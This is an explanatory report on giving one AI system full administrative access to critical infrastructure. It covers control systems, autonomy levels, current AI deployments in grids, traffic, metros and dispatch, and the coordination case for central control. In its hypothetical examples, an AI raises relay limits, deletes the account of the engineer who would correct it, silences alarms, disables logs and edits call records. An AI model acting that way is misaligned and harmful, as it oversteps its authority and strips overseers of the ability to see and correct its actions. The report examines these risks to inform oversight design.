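# Giving a single AI system full administrative access to a city's or nation's critical infrastructure: the arguments for and against

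## What would it mean to give one AI administrative access to infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and emergency communications, whose failure would endanger lives or the economy. Many separate public and private organisations run these systems today. The proposal would put one AI system in charge of all of them in a city or country, with administrative access to each. This access would let the AI change a system's settings, software, users and limits, as well as operate it.

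In the proposal's full form, the AI can also act without anyone's approval and change any limit on its own actions, and people have no ready way to revoke its access.

Security agencies treat granting even ordinary administrative access as a serious decision. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, warns that people with this access can make significant changes to systems, bypass security controls and read sensitive data. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. By this definition, an organisation that grants administrative rights has in practice decided to trust whoever holds them.

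The system given access would be an AI agent, which plans and takes actions through software tools with little or no human input at each step. ASD's ACSC, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists an agent's usual parts: a model that interprets the situation and picks actions, plus tools, outside data, memory and a set of privileges. The guidance, co-signed by agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, says these privileges directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce. It advises organisations never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access". Giving an agent full administrative access to critical infrastructure would go against this advice in the systems where mistakes do the most harm.

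### How control of a physical network works

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or move physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). Its basic unit is the control loop, described in NIST's 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. In a water-pumping station, for instance, the controller might speed up a pump until the pressure reaches its set point. These loops run continuously, in cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes. People often cannot keep up with the fast ones, so automatic control of infrastructure is old and uncontroversial.

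A network that covers a wide area needs a layer above the local control loops, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Operators use this software to monitor and command equipment across the network. A server in the control centre collects readings from each field site at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or every 60 seconds, shows them to the operators and sends back new set points. Meanwhile, small industrial computers at each site run the local loops. Some field devices also act without commands from the control centre. For example, a protective relay uses its own programming to disconnect a power line when the current becomes dangerous. In NIST's railway example, the SCADA system checks sections of track for the status of trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines, and it can stop a train before it reaches a flooded section.

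Engineers commonly sort all this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US infrastructure security agency wrote with eight other agencies, uses this version:

| Level | What sits there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices |
| 1 | Local controllers |
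| 2 | SCADA software and operators' screens for one process |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, with its historical records |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks |

The levels also act as barriers. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so a computer on the business network at Level 4 cannot send anything directly to Levels 2, 1 or 0. Some operators install a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the control network but not in. An AI with administrative access to everything would need a path through each of these barriers, or the authority to reconfigure them.

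Safety systems are separate from this hierarchy and block or stop dangerous states regardless of the main controller's commands. A refinery's safety system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it forces the process into a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controls. Some newer products combine the two, which makes it easier to pass information from the safety system to the controls but reduces their separation.

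Railways make a similar distinction. The National Academies' *A Transit Agency Guide to Evaluating Secondary Train Detection/Protection Systems* (2018) describes metros in which automatic train protection enforces each train's speed and the distance it may travel, while supervision software in the control room tracks trains, sets routes and keeps the timetable. Engineers class the supervisory tasks as "non-vital" and keeping trains apart as vital. In bypass mode, used mainly for recovery and emergencies, an attendant drives an individual train without speed enforcement from the train-control system.

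An administrator account alone may not give an AI control of the safety systems. Many of these systems are programmable, and anyone who can change their settings can change what counts as dangerous. NIST advises operators to leave the physical keys on controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is actively programming them. If the equipment has such a key and it does block changes, an AI that works only over the network cannot alter the program until a person turns the key. To give the AI strictly unimpeded access, operators would have to leave those keys in the programming position or replace the equipment.

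### Four kinds of right

Suppose engineers have set the relay on a power line to disconnect it at 1,000 amperes, and the line is carrying 900. An AI that can only read data sees the 900-ampere reading. If it is also allowed to advise, it can suggest that an operator shift some of the load to another line. If it is allowed to operate the equipment within limits, it can open and close the switches itself, but the relay still disconnects the line at 1,000 amperes. If it is allowed to change the limits, it can raise the threshold to 1,200 amperes or delete the account of the engineer who would lower it again.

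Granting an AI administrative access is a larger step than letting it read data, give advice or operate equipment, because an administrator can change the limits that engineers set.

People discussing central control often conflate sharing information, coordinating decisions and holding unlimited rights. Sharing information requires very little access. CISA encourages designs that push data out of the OT network for an AI to analyse, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. Coordination requires more access, but a grid operator and a metro can agree to stagger the restart of trains after a power cut without either gaining the right to change the other's settings. To justify administrative access, an argument for joint planning must also show why the planner needs to be able to change each system's limits.

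### Breadth, depth and revocability

Proposals for AI in infrastructure vary in at least three ways. Breadth is how much infrastructure the AI can reach, from one pumping station to every network in the country. Depth is what the AI is allowed to do, from giving advice to administering the systems. Revocability is how quickly and by what means people can take its rights away.

Depth has the longest history of study. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such ladders back to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. A recent ladder, in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), has five rungs:

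- observe only;
- analyse and recommend;
- act after human approval;
- act alone within a bounded envelope of authority;
- act and also delegate bounded authority to subordinates.

Two frameworks for AI autonomy limit what the AI can do even at the highest level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that a group mostly at ExxonMobil's engineering company built for its own use. At its highest level, agents make and carry out decisions without human intervention, but within policies and boundaries that people set beforehand. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include grid and rail operators, uses three forms: human control with AI assistance, joint decisions, and full AI-based control. Under "full" control, a human operator still directs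 a set of automatic functions and can return to finer manual control when something breaks. Neither framework has a level for an AI that rewrites its own boundaries, so unimpeded access falls outside both.

One network can also need several levels of autonomy at once. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) would let automation balance electrical load in milliseconds without human involvement, because people are too slow. They would require human approval before the steps that restore service after a failure, where an error could do major harm. In an unexpected crisis, people would set the goals and limits. How much autonomy an AI should have is therefore better decided for each function than for a whole grid.

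Revoking an AI's access does not undo what it has already done. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. An engineer might cut off an AI's account in a second, but a transformer that the AI had already overloaded would stay broken. Zheng and colleagues contrast changes to a software repository, which can be rolled back, with control commands to an industrial chemical process, which cannot. The service also has to keep running after access is revoked. CISA asks for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control. Without one, switching the AI off may cause too much disruption for operators to use that option.

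A system can be high on one of the three scales and low on another. For example, a forecasting tool that serves every utility in a country is broad but shallow, while an agent that administers the computers of a single waterworks is narrow but deep. The full proposal is at the far end of all three scales, and evidence that supports moving along one of them is little help in judging the other two.

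### What "a single system" can mean

The phrase covers three arrangements, and they fail in different ways.

"One AI" can mean one model that many operators use. The grid company and the metro each run their own copy, with separate accounts and separate limits, much as two firms can buy the same operating system. The two operators are less independent than they look. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's science agency CSIRO, points out that compromising the data, model or update channel behind an AI can expose otherwise independent organisations in the same way.

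Giving one AI administrative access can mean giving one running system live access to all the networks at the same time. Such a system need not be a single program. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system containing one or more models. Some agents can also create sub-agents for parts of a task. The parts count as one system because they work under common direction and share one set of access rights.

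"One AI" can also mean that one organisation is in command, such as a ministry or company, even if it directs several AI systems from different suppliers. A stolen password is most dangerous when there is a single running system. A flaw in a model threatens everyone who uses that model, and an abusive government or owner is a danger whenever one body is in command. The full proposal comes closest to combining all three meanings.

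### A city of one million people

The difference between the rights is easier to see in an invented city with one million residents, a grid operator, a metro and an emergency dispatch centre. The three organisations have separate control rooms, and their staff telephone each other when trouble in one service affects another.

| Service | Operating within limits | What full administrative access adds |
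|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Switch lines in and out; adjust voltage set points | Change the thresholds on protective relays; rewrite controller programs; silence alarms |
| Metro | Set routes; hold or release trains; impose temporary speed restrictions | Change the speed and movement limits in train protection; alter the interlocking, which stops signallers from setting conflicting routes |
| Emergency dispatch | Assign ambulances and fire engines; reorder the queue as calls come in | Rewrite the rules that rank calls; redirect phone lines; edit the record of who called and when |

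In each organisation the AI could also create and delete user accounts, install software and turn off the logs. It would therefore control whether anyone else could see a mistake or correct it.

Operating rights, the middle column, can also cause harm. Metro supervision software marks out the work zones where crews are on the track, a job engineers class as non-vital. An AI with only operating rights could still endanger those crews by clearing a zone too early. Restricting an AI to operating rights reduces what it can do but does not make each permitted action safe, so the limits themselves need care.

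The attraction of giving one AI administrative access to the power grid, the metro and ambulance dispatch is that it could coordinate all three in a single plan. For example, it could bring trains to stations, then cut power to their line to save the rest of the grid, and send ambulances around the closed streets. The same access would let one wrong change affect a relay, a train and an ambulance queue before the three control rooms could confer.

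### Hardened and trusted

In a trusted deployment, safety depends on the AI's good conduct, and so on its training, its record in tests and the confidence of the people who installed it. Hardening means building limits, barriers and fallbacks into the system and its surroundings so that safety does not depend on that conduct. A related term, "bounded deployment", means using an AI system while deliberately limiting its authority, its connections and how far any harm could spread. Thapa and colleagues list some means of doing this, including narrow permissions, isolation, the ability to undo changes and points where a person must give approval.

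Neither word describes how capable the AI is. Zheng and colleagues compare AI agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature first. They rated a working data-engineering agent as highly capable but permitted it a lower level of autonomy. Conversely, a simple program is sometimes allowed to act freely within a small, closed task. An excellent AI could therefore run much of the invented city's routine work under a hardened design, though the work would be somewhat slower and more expensive.

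Unimpeded access, though, rules out hardening by definition. The European Union's AI Act, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, calls where relevant for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override itself, and an AI with unimpeded access has none. Once the AI can change the setting of the relay on the city's power line, the relay's protection against the AI's mistakes depends on the AI's own judgement about when to leave the setting alone.

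## How much of today's infrastructure does AI already run?

AI directly controls very little of today's infrastructure. Most of the AI in power grids forecasts demand, searches through data or advises operators. In a few areas, such as traffic lights and data-centre cooling, AI sends commands itself, but only for a narrow task. As of December 2026, no publicly known deployment gives one AI administrative access to several services.

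The table places the main examples on the scales of breadth, depth and revocability.

| Example | Breadth | Depth | How people take control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tools in Texas | One grid | Supplies information | Operators use another forecast |
| Siemens Energy's switching tool (prototype) | One utility's network | Recommends actions | Operators decline the recommendation |
| Google's data-centre cooling | Single sites | Operates within limits | Operators leave AI mode and ordinary controls resume |
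| AI traffic signals in Shanghai | Over 1,200 junctions | Sets signal timings | Police set the lights by hand, as they did before |
| Driverless metro (mostly fixed software) | One line | Drives trains within limits | Control-room staff stop trains; attendants drive them |
| Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen | One emergency call service | Advises | Dispatchers rely on their own judgement |

### Old automation and learned models

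The protective relay in the earlier example guards a single power line. Automatic generation control, which also long predates AI, covers a far wider area. Every few seconds, a computer in the control centre calculates how far a region's generation has drifted from its target. Engineers call this number the area control error (ACE):

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

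B is a negative number that engineers set for each region, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. Suppose a region should be exporting 500 megawatts but is exporting 480, and the frequency has fallen from 60 hertz to 59.98. If B is −100, the export shortfall and the frequency drop each contribute −20 megawatts, so the error is −40 megawatts. The computer then signals the region's power stations to produce about 40 megawatts more.

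No one approves each of these orders, so grid operators already accept broad automatic control that acts on its own. But an engineer can calculate the formula's output by hand for any reading, and the program isn't permitted to alter a relay.

A learned model infers its own rule from past data, so engineers can test it on thousands of cases and still not know how it will respond to conditions unlike any of them. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 review from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues warn that a poorly trained model could push a grid past its limits. They describe a hybrid in which a neural network proposes an action and a conventional physics calculation checks it before it takes effect.

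### Forecasts, studies and alarms

Grid operators want learned models for forecasting because errors can be expensive. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is adopting a Google weather model. Its finance chief told Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026) that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that buying emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

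ERCOT, the grid operator that manages 90% of Texas's electrical load, described two machine-learning forecasting tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts demand from large customers that can vary their use. Both update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead, but neither sends commands to batteries or customers.

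AI can also speed up studies of what might go wrong. ERCOT limits the range of its real-time studies because the calculations take too long, and it suggests machine learning could widen that range. The Southwest Power Pool, another US grid operator, takes 18 to 27 months to study how a new power station would affect its network. It expects an AI tool to cut that time by up to 80%, though applicants will still be able to choose the conventional study.

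A third use is sorting alarms and reports. California's grid operator has piloted Genie, an assistant that reads free-text outage reports, links them to weather and SCADA data, and summarises them for operators. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, is developing a tool to find the faulty inputs behind strange market prices, because some errors can go undetected for more than six months under its current rules.

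These uses are still far from universal. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for managing equipment and planning. Only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting, and operators preferred software that advises them. In 2024, a white paper on AI in real-time operations from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, already treated the technology mainly as an aid to human operators.

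In some cases, though, AI already acts on a live network. Entergy, a utility in Louisiana, uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail, and its system can reroute power automatically. Stewart and colleagues relay a report that it has prevented 536 outages, though any such count depends on an estimate of what would have failed otherwise.

Stewart and colleagues describe a few commercial tools that go further by adjusting protection settings on their own as the grid changes, and give a Google product as the example. Such a tool can change some of the limits it operates within. This is the closest the grid comes to giving an AI administrative access, though only over one kind of setting. In their review, they recommend keeping a fallback and a manual option for such high-consequence uses.

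### The Genesis Mission

The largest recent American effort to bring AI into grid operations is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy research programme. On 22 July 2026 the department announced 278 projects, several of them aimed at the grid. POWER, a trade magazine, reported that nearly all are Phase I awards, which test whether an approach works before anyone puts it into service.

Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory described AI models trained on voltages, power flows and frequencies instead of text. He said they could run some studies up to a thousand times faster, so operators could examine many more possible scenarios than the handful they examine now. Such a model could be very useful without controlling any equipment.

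Siemens Energy's project comes closer to controlling the grid. The company is working with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and Orlando's utility on software that will generate safe switching options and rank them by risk. Electricity divides among all available paths, so opening a switch in one place can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere, but good combinations of switches are hard to find because each change shifts the flow everywhere. Although the project has "autonomous" in its title, operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it.

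Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are testing similar support for operators facing storms, wildfires and attacks, AZoM reported in 2026. They run the scenarios in the laboratory's control centre. They note that a large data centre can change its demand within tens of milliseconds, before an operator could read a recommendation. An automatic device has to respond to a change that fast, but it could be a local controller with a single job and would not need authority over the rest of the grid.

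### What holds utilities back

Utilities give several practical reasons for adopting AI slowly. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and scattered across departments, and few of its staff have experience with machine learning. Security standards also restrict its use of cloud computing, which companies in other industries usually use to train their models. Older equipment is another obstacle. Latitude Media's *The state of utility AI adoption* reports that a former head of innovation at Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, told a conference that a data-rich tool could overwhelm a utility's existing systems.

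Accountability is a harder problem because better data will not solve it. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. That may be tolerable for a forecast, since the next day's weather will expose an error, but investigators would need a record of what the system did and why after a wrong switching command.

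Regulators also affect the pace of AI adoption. In *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* (Colman, 2026), supporters of the new tools say that years of rejections had discouraged power companies from pursuing them. Some regulators are trying to find out what AI is already in use. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities in September 2026 to report on their AI twice a year, starting within 60 days. The commission also wants a full inventory of uses because it considers their extent unclear. In October, Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar review of electric, gas and water systems, according to *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026).

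The public record may therefore miss some deployments. Santee Cooper, for example, plans to let AI agents carry out multi-step processes on their own but declined to tell Utility Dive which ones. Its finance chief said accountability and risk management would stay with people.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google's data centre cooling is an early case of a machine-learning model moving from advice to direct control. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a model had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The model recommended settings for pumps, chillers and other equipment, and operators checked and applied them. Operators found this laborious, so by 2018 Google had let a new version send commands itself.

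Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. It discarded options that broke its safety constraints or whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen commands against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could switch the cooling back to conventional rules at any time. Google reported that energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over several months.

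Google increased the model's authority only slightly, letting it choose settings but not remove the checks on them. Google also owned the buildings and could watch each one closely, whereas a grid operator shares its network with many other companies. Similar controllers now manage heating and cooling in other large buildings, and RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* gives modelled estimates of how they could help the grid.

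### City Brain and traffic lights

The Chinese technology company Alibaba launched City Brain in Hangzhou in 2016. Despite its name, the system has mostly managed traffic. It combines camera images with traffic and weather data, estimates how vehicles are moving and adjusts traffic lights to suit. It also detects accidents and alerts the police, who decide how to respond. Other cities have since adopted versions of it, some with added functions such as tracking pollution.

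The reported gains are large. In its first year or so, City Brain controlled the lights at 128 Hangzhou junctions, and average speeds on those roads rose by 15.3%, according to Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China*. The city told China Daily (2018) that Hangzhou was among China's three most congested cities in 2015 and fell to 48th in the congestion ranking within a year of the pilot's launch. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* reports that it fell from fifth in 2016 to 57th in 2018, largely because of City Brain.

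The rankings are weak evidence of City Brain's effect on traffic. Controlling the lights at 128 junctions could hardly have transformed traffic across a city of millions, and a city's ranking can also improve because traffic gets worse elsewhere or a new metro line opens. The speed figure is more direct evidence, but it needs to be compared with speeds on similar roads that City Brain did not control.

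There is little independent evidence. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, an academic case study by Guo and Leong, also finds better traffic flow in pilot corridors, but planners choose those corridors and may pick the ones with the most room to improve. City Brain probably helped on some roads, but nobody has shown how much of Hangzhou's overall improvement it caused.

The Shanghai traffic police's newer AI system was managing signals at more than 1,200 junctions by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026). Average speeds rose by 4.1% at individual junctions, 14.3% on 15 priority roads and 12% across five central areas. In one case, the AI traced a jam near a hospital to cars queuing on the road for its full car park. Police then coordinated the lights at 20 surrounding junctions. Navigation companies' data showed speeds 13.2% higher there, even though traffic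 had grown by 14.9%.

In Shanghai, the AI changes signal timings directly, sometimes holding vehicles at one junction so they do not congest the next. It can also propose new lane layouts, which people have to approve and build. Officers who used to adjust the lights by hand during rush hour now do other work, so they get less practice at controlling the lights themselves.

Beijing has set a narrower limit. At 19 junctions, AI can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds, and the congestion index there fell by about 19%, according to People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026). A bad decision within that range would usually make drivers wait only a little longer. Signal cabinets also ordinarily contain a safety device that prevents conflicting green lights, even if the software commands them. An AI with administrative access to the signals could change the 15-second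 cap, and perhaps the safety device's settings too.

### Driverless metros

Driverless metros are a common example of machines running critical infrastructure. Lille, in France, opened one in 1983. The industry ranks metros by grade of automation, and at the highest, Grade 4, trains run with no staff on board. Most of the software behind these trains follows rules that engineers wrote and does not learn from data.

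A driverless line keeps supervision software, interlocking and train protection separate, and adds a program that drives each train within the limits train protection sets. Before granting a route, the interlocking checks that the track is clear and the points are in position. If the supervision software requests routes for two trains through the same crossing at once, the interlocking grants one and holds the other train back.

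Engineers keep the interlocking separate so that a bad request from the complicated, frequently updated software cannot cause a collision. The interlocking's rules are also few and fixed enough for engineers to check exhaustively before a line opens. A learned model could plan the timetable or decide which train to hold after a delay without weakening this protection, but replacing the interlocking with the model would remove it.

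Driverless metros show that a railway can run without a person in the cab, but not that it can run without independent limits. Control room staff still watch the line and can stop trains, and attendants can usually drive them when the automation fails.

### Emergency calls and vehicles

AI can help emergency services recognise what is wrong and reach people sooner. A randomised trial in Copenhagen, published by Blomberg and colleagues in 2021, provides unusually good evidence on the first. The trial used a model that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and it flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 calls. The researchers showed dispatchers the alert for only about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

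Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one in eight flagged calls was a confirmed cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had good reason to keep using their own judgement. The model is several years old, and a newer one might do better. But the trial measured the outcome that matters, whether dispatchers recognised more cardiac arrests with the alert, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

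For vehicles, the main reported gains come from City Brain, which can change the lights ahead of an ambulance or fire engine. China Daily reported that it had cut an average of seven minutes from the missions of police, fire, ambulance and other special vehicles. That is a substantial benefit if correct, but the figure comes from an official account, without the random assignment that makes the Copenhagen result persuasive.

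In both systems, people decide whether to send an ambulance. The Copenhagen model cannot send one, and City Brain clears the road for one that a dispatcher has already sent.

### AI across several services

The closest thing to a city-wide AI in 2026 may be in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen in southern China. Its government uses an agent called Long Xiao Er, which combines weather forecasts, sensor readings and reports from the public. Before a typhoon in July, the agent analysed more than 740,000 images, found over 900 problems and sent some 2,800 warnings to staff, according to Airport Technology's *From insight to action*. That article is sponsored content from Huawei, which promotes the agent, so the numbers need independent confirmation. The agent has only limited rights to control equipment. Even by Huawei's account, its work in the typhoon was to tell people where to go and what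 to check.

Guangzhou has 20 government AI agents and plans to have 50 by the end of the year. One of them does office work for 55 agencies and 26,000 public servants. Hong Kong has announced plans for its own AI "city brain". Neither city has publicly claimed that its AI has the authority to reconfigure a power grid, a railway and an ambulance service together.

"One AI" in the sense of a model shared by many utilities is closer to reality. Small utilities often buy tools with AI already built in and, as Stewart and colleagues note, have little power to make suppliers change them. One supplier, Itron, has a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, including smart meters. It is adding Nvidia hardware so that AI models on the devices themselves can forecast local demand, adjust voltage and detect faults. A model could spread this way to many utilities without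 any government deciding to put one AI in charge.

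## What is the case for putting one AI in charge?

Power, gas, water and transport networks depend on one another, yet separate organisations plan and run them. The strongest case for a single AI controller starts from that mismatch:

1. Infrastructure networks depend on one another, so a decision in one can do damage in another.
2. Separate operators coordinate badly, because each sees mainly its own network and answers to its own customers.
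3. An AI that could see every network would coordinate them faster and better than the operators do.
4. Approval steps and fixed limits waste that advantage, by delaying the AI or ruling out some of its best plans.
5. The AI should therefore have unimpeded access to all the networks.

The first three premises are about coordination and have good evidence behind them, while the conclusion is about access rights. The only link between them is the claim that approvals and limits waste the advantage, which has the least evidence. The argument also assumes that an AI skilled enough to coordinate the networks is safe enough to hold these rights, which is a separate question.

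### How one power cut can cause another

Suppose the grid operator in the invented city is 100 MW short on a cold evening. It cuts off a district that uses 100 MW, which should restore the balance. But the district contains the electric compressors that push gas to a 60 MW power plant. The compressors stop, the plant runs out of fuel, and the operator has to find another 60 MW. If each home draws 2 kilowatts, the mistake blacks out 30,000 more homes.

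The next district might contain compressors too. If every megawatt the operator cuts also disables 0.6 MW of generation, the cuts add up like this:

100 + 60 + 36 + 21.6 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 250 MW

At a ratio of 1 or more, cutting customers off would never close the gap.

An AI monitoring both the gas and power networks would recognize that the power cut would affect the compressors and cut a different district instead, so the shortage would stay at 100 MW. This is a large gain from seeing all the networks together, but it depends only on knowing which circuit feeds the compressors. A human operator who knew that could make the same choice with the access rights operators have today.

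### Texas, February 2021

A loop of this kind contributed to the Texas blackouts of February 2021. The official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, the grid reliability body.

The frequency of the Texas grid began to fall soon after midnight on 15 February as power stations failed in the cold. At one point, ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire grid. They prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers, which removed up to 20,000 MW of demand at the worst point. The outages reached over 4.5 million Texans and lasted up to four days in some homes. At least 210 people died during the freeze, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide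 poisoning.

Some of those cuts disrupted the gas supply. Utilities keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, that they try not to disconnect, but most of the gas production and processing sites in the inquiry's survey were not on these lists or otherwise protected. ERCOT decides how much load to cut, and local utilities choose which circuits to disconnect. ERCOT did not foresee that its orders would shut down gas sites and leave power stations with even less fuel.

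This is real support for the claim that separate operators coordinate badly. How much of the disaster it explains is harder to say. Storms were bringing down power lines at the same time, and FERC and NERC could not separate gas sites that lost power to the weather from those that lost it to deliberate cuts. Some of their figures suggest that the loop made a bad situation worse but did not create it:

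- Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% were already in trouble before anyone ordered a cut.
- Power loss accounted for 15% of the fall in gas processing on 14 February, before the cuts, and 21% on 17 February.

Freezing was the bigger problem. FERC's summary of its inquiry, *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021), attributes 43.3% of the decline in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5% to power losses of every kind. According to the summary, protecting four types of power-plant component from ice could have reduced outages in ERCOT's region by 67%. An AI with administrator rights could not have insulated pipes. It also could not have imported much power, because the lines joining Texas to its neighbours could bring in only slightly more than 1,000 MW.

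Two utilities in the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool avoided the problem by contacting gas companies during the storm. They either left the gas sites connected or checked that the sites had their own generators. Another utility, with many oil and gas wells in its area, cut power to some of them and received no complaints.

The remedies afterwards mostly concerned information and priorities. A Texas law of June 2021 set up a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas sites that power stations rely on, and to update the map every year. It also required the state's electricity and gas regulators to write joint rules on which gas sites count as critical. The form gas companies used to apply for critical status needed fixing too, because the old version excluded "field services", which could have discouraged companies from applying for their production sites. None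 of these changes allowed one network's operator to alter another's settings.

A supporter of central control can fairly reply that people had been warned. This was the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger the American grid, and an inquiry into the 2011 freeze had already recommended better preparation. When FERC and NERC asked generator owners and operators in Texas and the southern part of the Midcontinent grid, more than 40% said they had not adopted specific recommendations from that inquiry or from NERC's winter guideline. An AI might have kept better track of the unfinished work. But that work was physical and cost money, so the AI would have needed power over the companies' budgets and crews, which goes well beyond access to their computers.

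### Planning repairs together

Joint optimisation, which means searching for one plan that suits several networks at once, offers a different kind of benefit. Repairs after a disaster are a good test of this because researchers have directly compared central and separate planning for them.

Suppose a storm floods a metro tunnel in the invented city and brings down two power lines. The grid operator has one crew, which needs a day to repair each line. Line A serves 12,000 homes. Line B serves 8,000 homes and the pumps that drain the tunnel, which takes them a day.

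| | Grid operator plans alone | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Crew repairs line A | Crew repairs line B |
| Day 2 | Crew repairs line B | Crew repairs line A; pumps drain the tunnel |
| Day 3 | Pumps drain the tunnel | Metro runs |
| Day 4 | Metro runs | |

The joint plan reopens the metro a day sooner but leaves 4,000 more homes without power on the second day. The grid operator answers to the people in those homes, not to the metro's passengers, so its choice of line A was reasonable.

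Sharkey, Cavdaroglu and colleagues (2014), in *Interdependent Network Restoration*, studied this problem with a computer model of linked networks. They drew on incidents after Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. Road crews, for example, could not clear fallen trees until a power crew had inspected the lines tangled in them. A telephone company had to keep refuelling the generator at a mobile-phone mast if grid power was not restored there in time.

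One study modeled a central planner that controls the repair resources of every network and looks for the schedule that restores the most service over the whole recovery, weighted by customer demand. It then split the planning among separate operators and measured how much worse the recovery was. Operators could greatly reduce that loss by sharing their repair plans.

Coordination therefore brings a real gain, but much of it is available without a central controller. The central planner in the model was an ordinary optimisation program that sent crews to repair sites, and it did not need permission to reset a relay. Someone also had to decide how much weight to give each service. A more capable AI would find better schedules for a given set of weights, but it could not learn from the data how many homes without power should count as much as a day without metro service.

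Sharing plans can take too long. In the best version, each operator publishes its plan, sees the others' and revises its own, and they repeat this until nobody wants to change anything. Smith, González and colleagues (2017) proved in *Interdependent Network Recovery Games* that under certain conditions the revisions never end. Even when they do end, the calculations and negotiations take more time than a damaged city can spare.

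They proposed a quicker method in which operators take turns choosing repairs, which always reaches a settlement. In simulated earthquakes on data from a real set of networks, it produced plans further from the best one than full sharing did, especially after extreme damage. The order of turns had little effect on the total cost but a large effect on who bore it.

A central decision-maker can settle disagreements between operators, which is a real advantage over having the operators only exchange plans. This requires authority to choose between plans, but not full administrative access. Sharkey and colleagues observed a weaker form of coordination in hurricane exercises in New Hanover County, North Carolina. County emergency managers passed information between the private companies and advised them on priorities, while the companies kept control of their own repairs. A city could go further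 and let such an office, or an AI working for it, make a binding choice if the operators haven't agreed by a deadline.

### What better control of demand is worth

AI can help a single network as well, by matching supply and demand more closely. Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Park (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid*, point out that it can better predict when wind and solar power will be available and adjust storage and consumption to suit. RAND has published estimates of what some of these uses are worth, based on a model of one bitterly cold week in Europe:

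| Use of AI | What it does | Modelled effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction | Adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to waste less energy | More than doubled energy reserves; cut average costs by around 10% |
| Load shifting | Moves consumption to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until evening | Little effect on prices; better reserves and smoother demand |
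| Wind-farm control | Adjusts turbines automatically | Almost no savings |

Doubling reserves in a cold week is a big improvement. In the 100 MW example, with enough load reduction beforehand, the operator might not have needed to cut anyone off. But one simulated week is weak evidence about a whole year, or about a grid with a different mix of heating and power stations.

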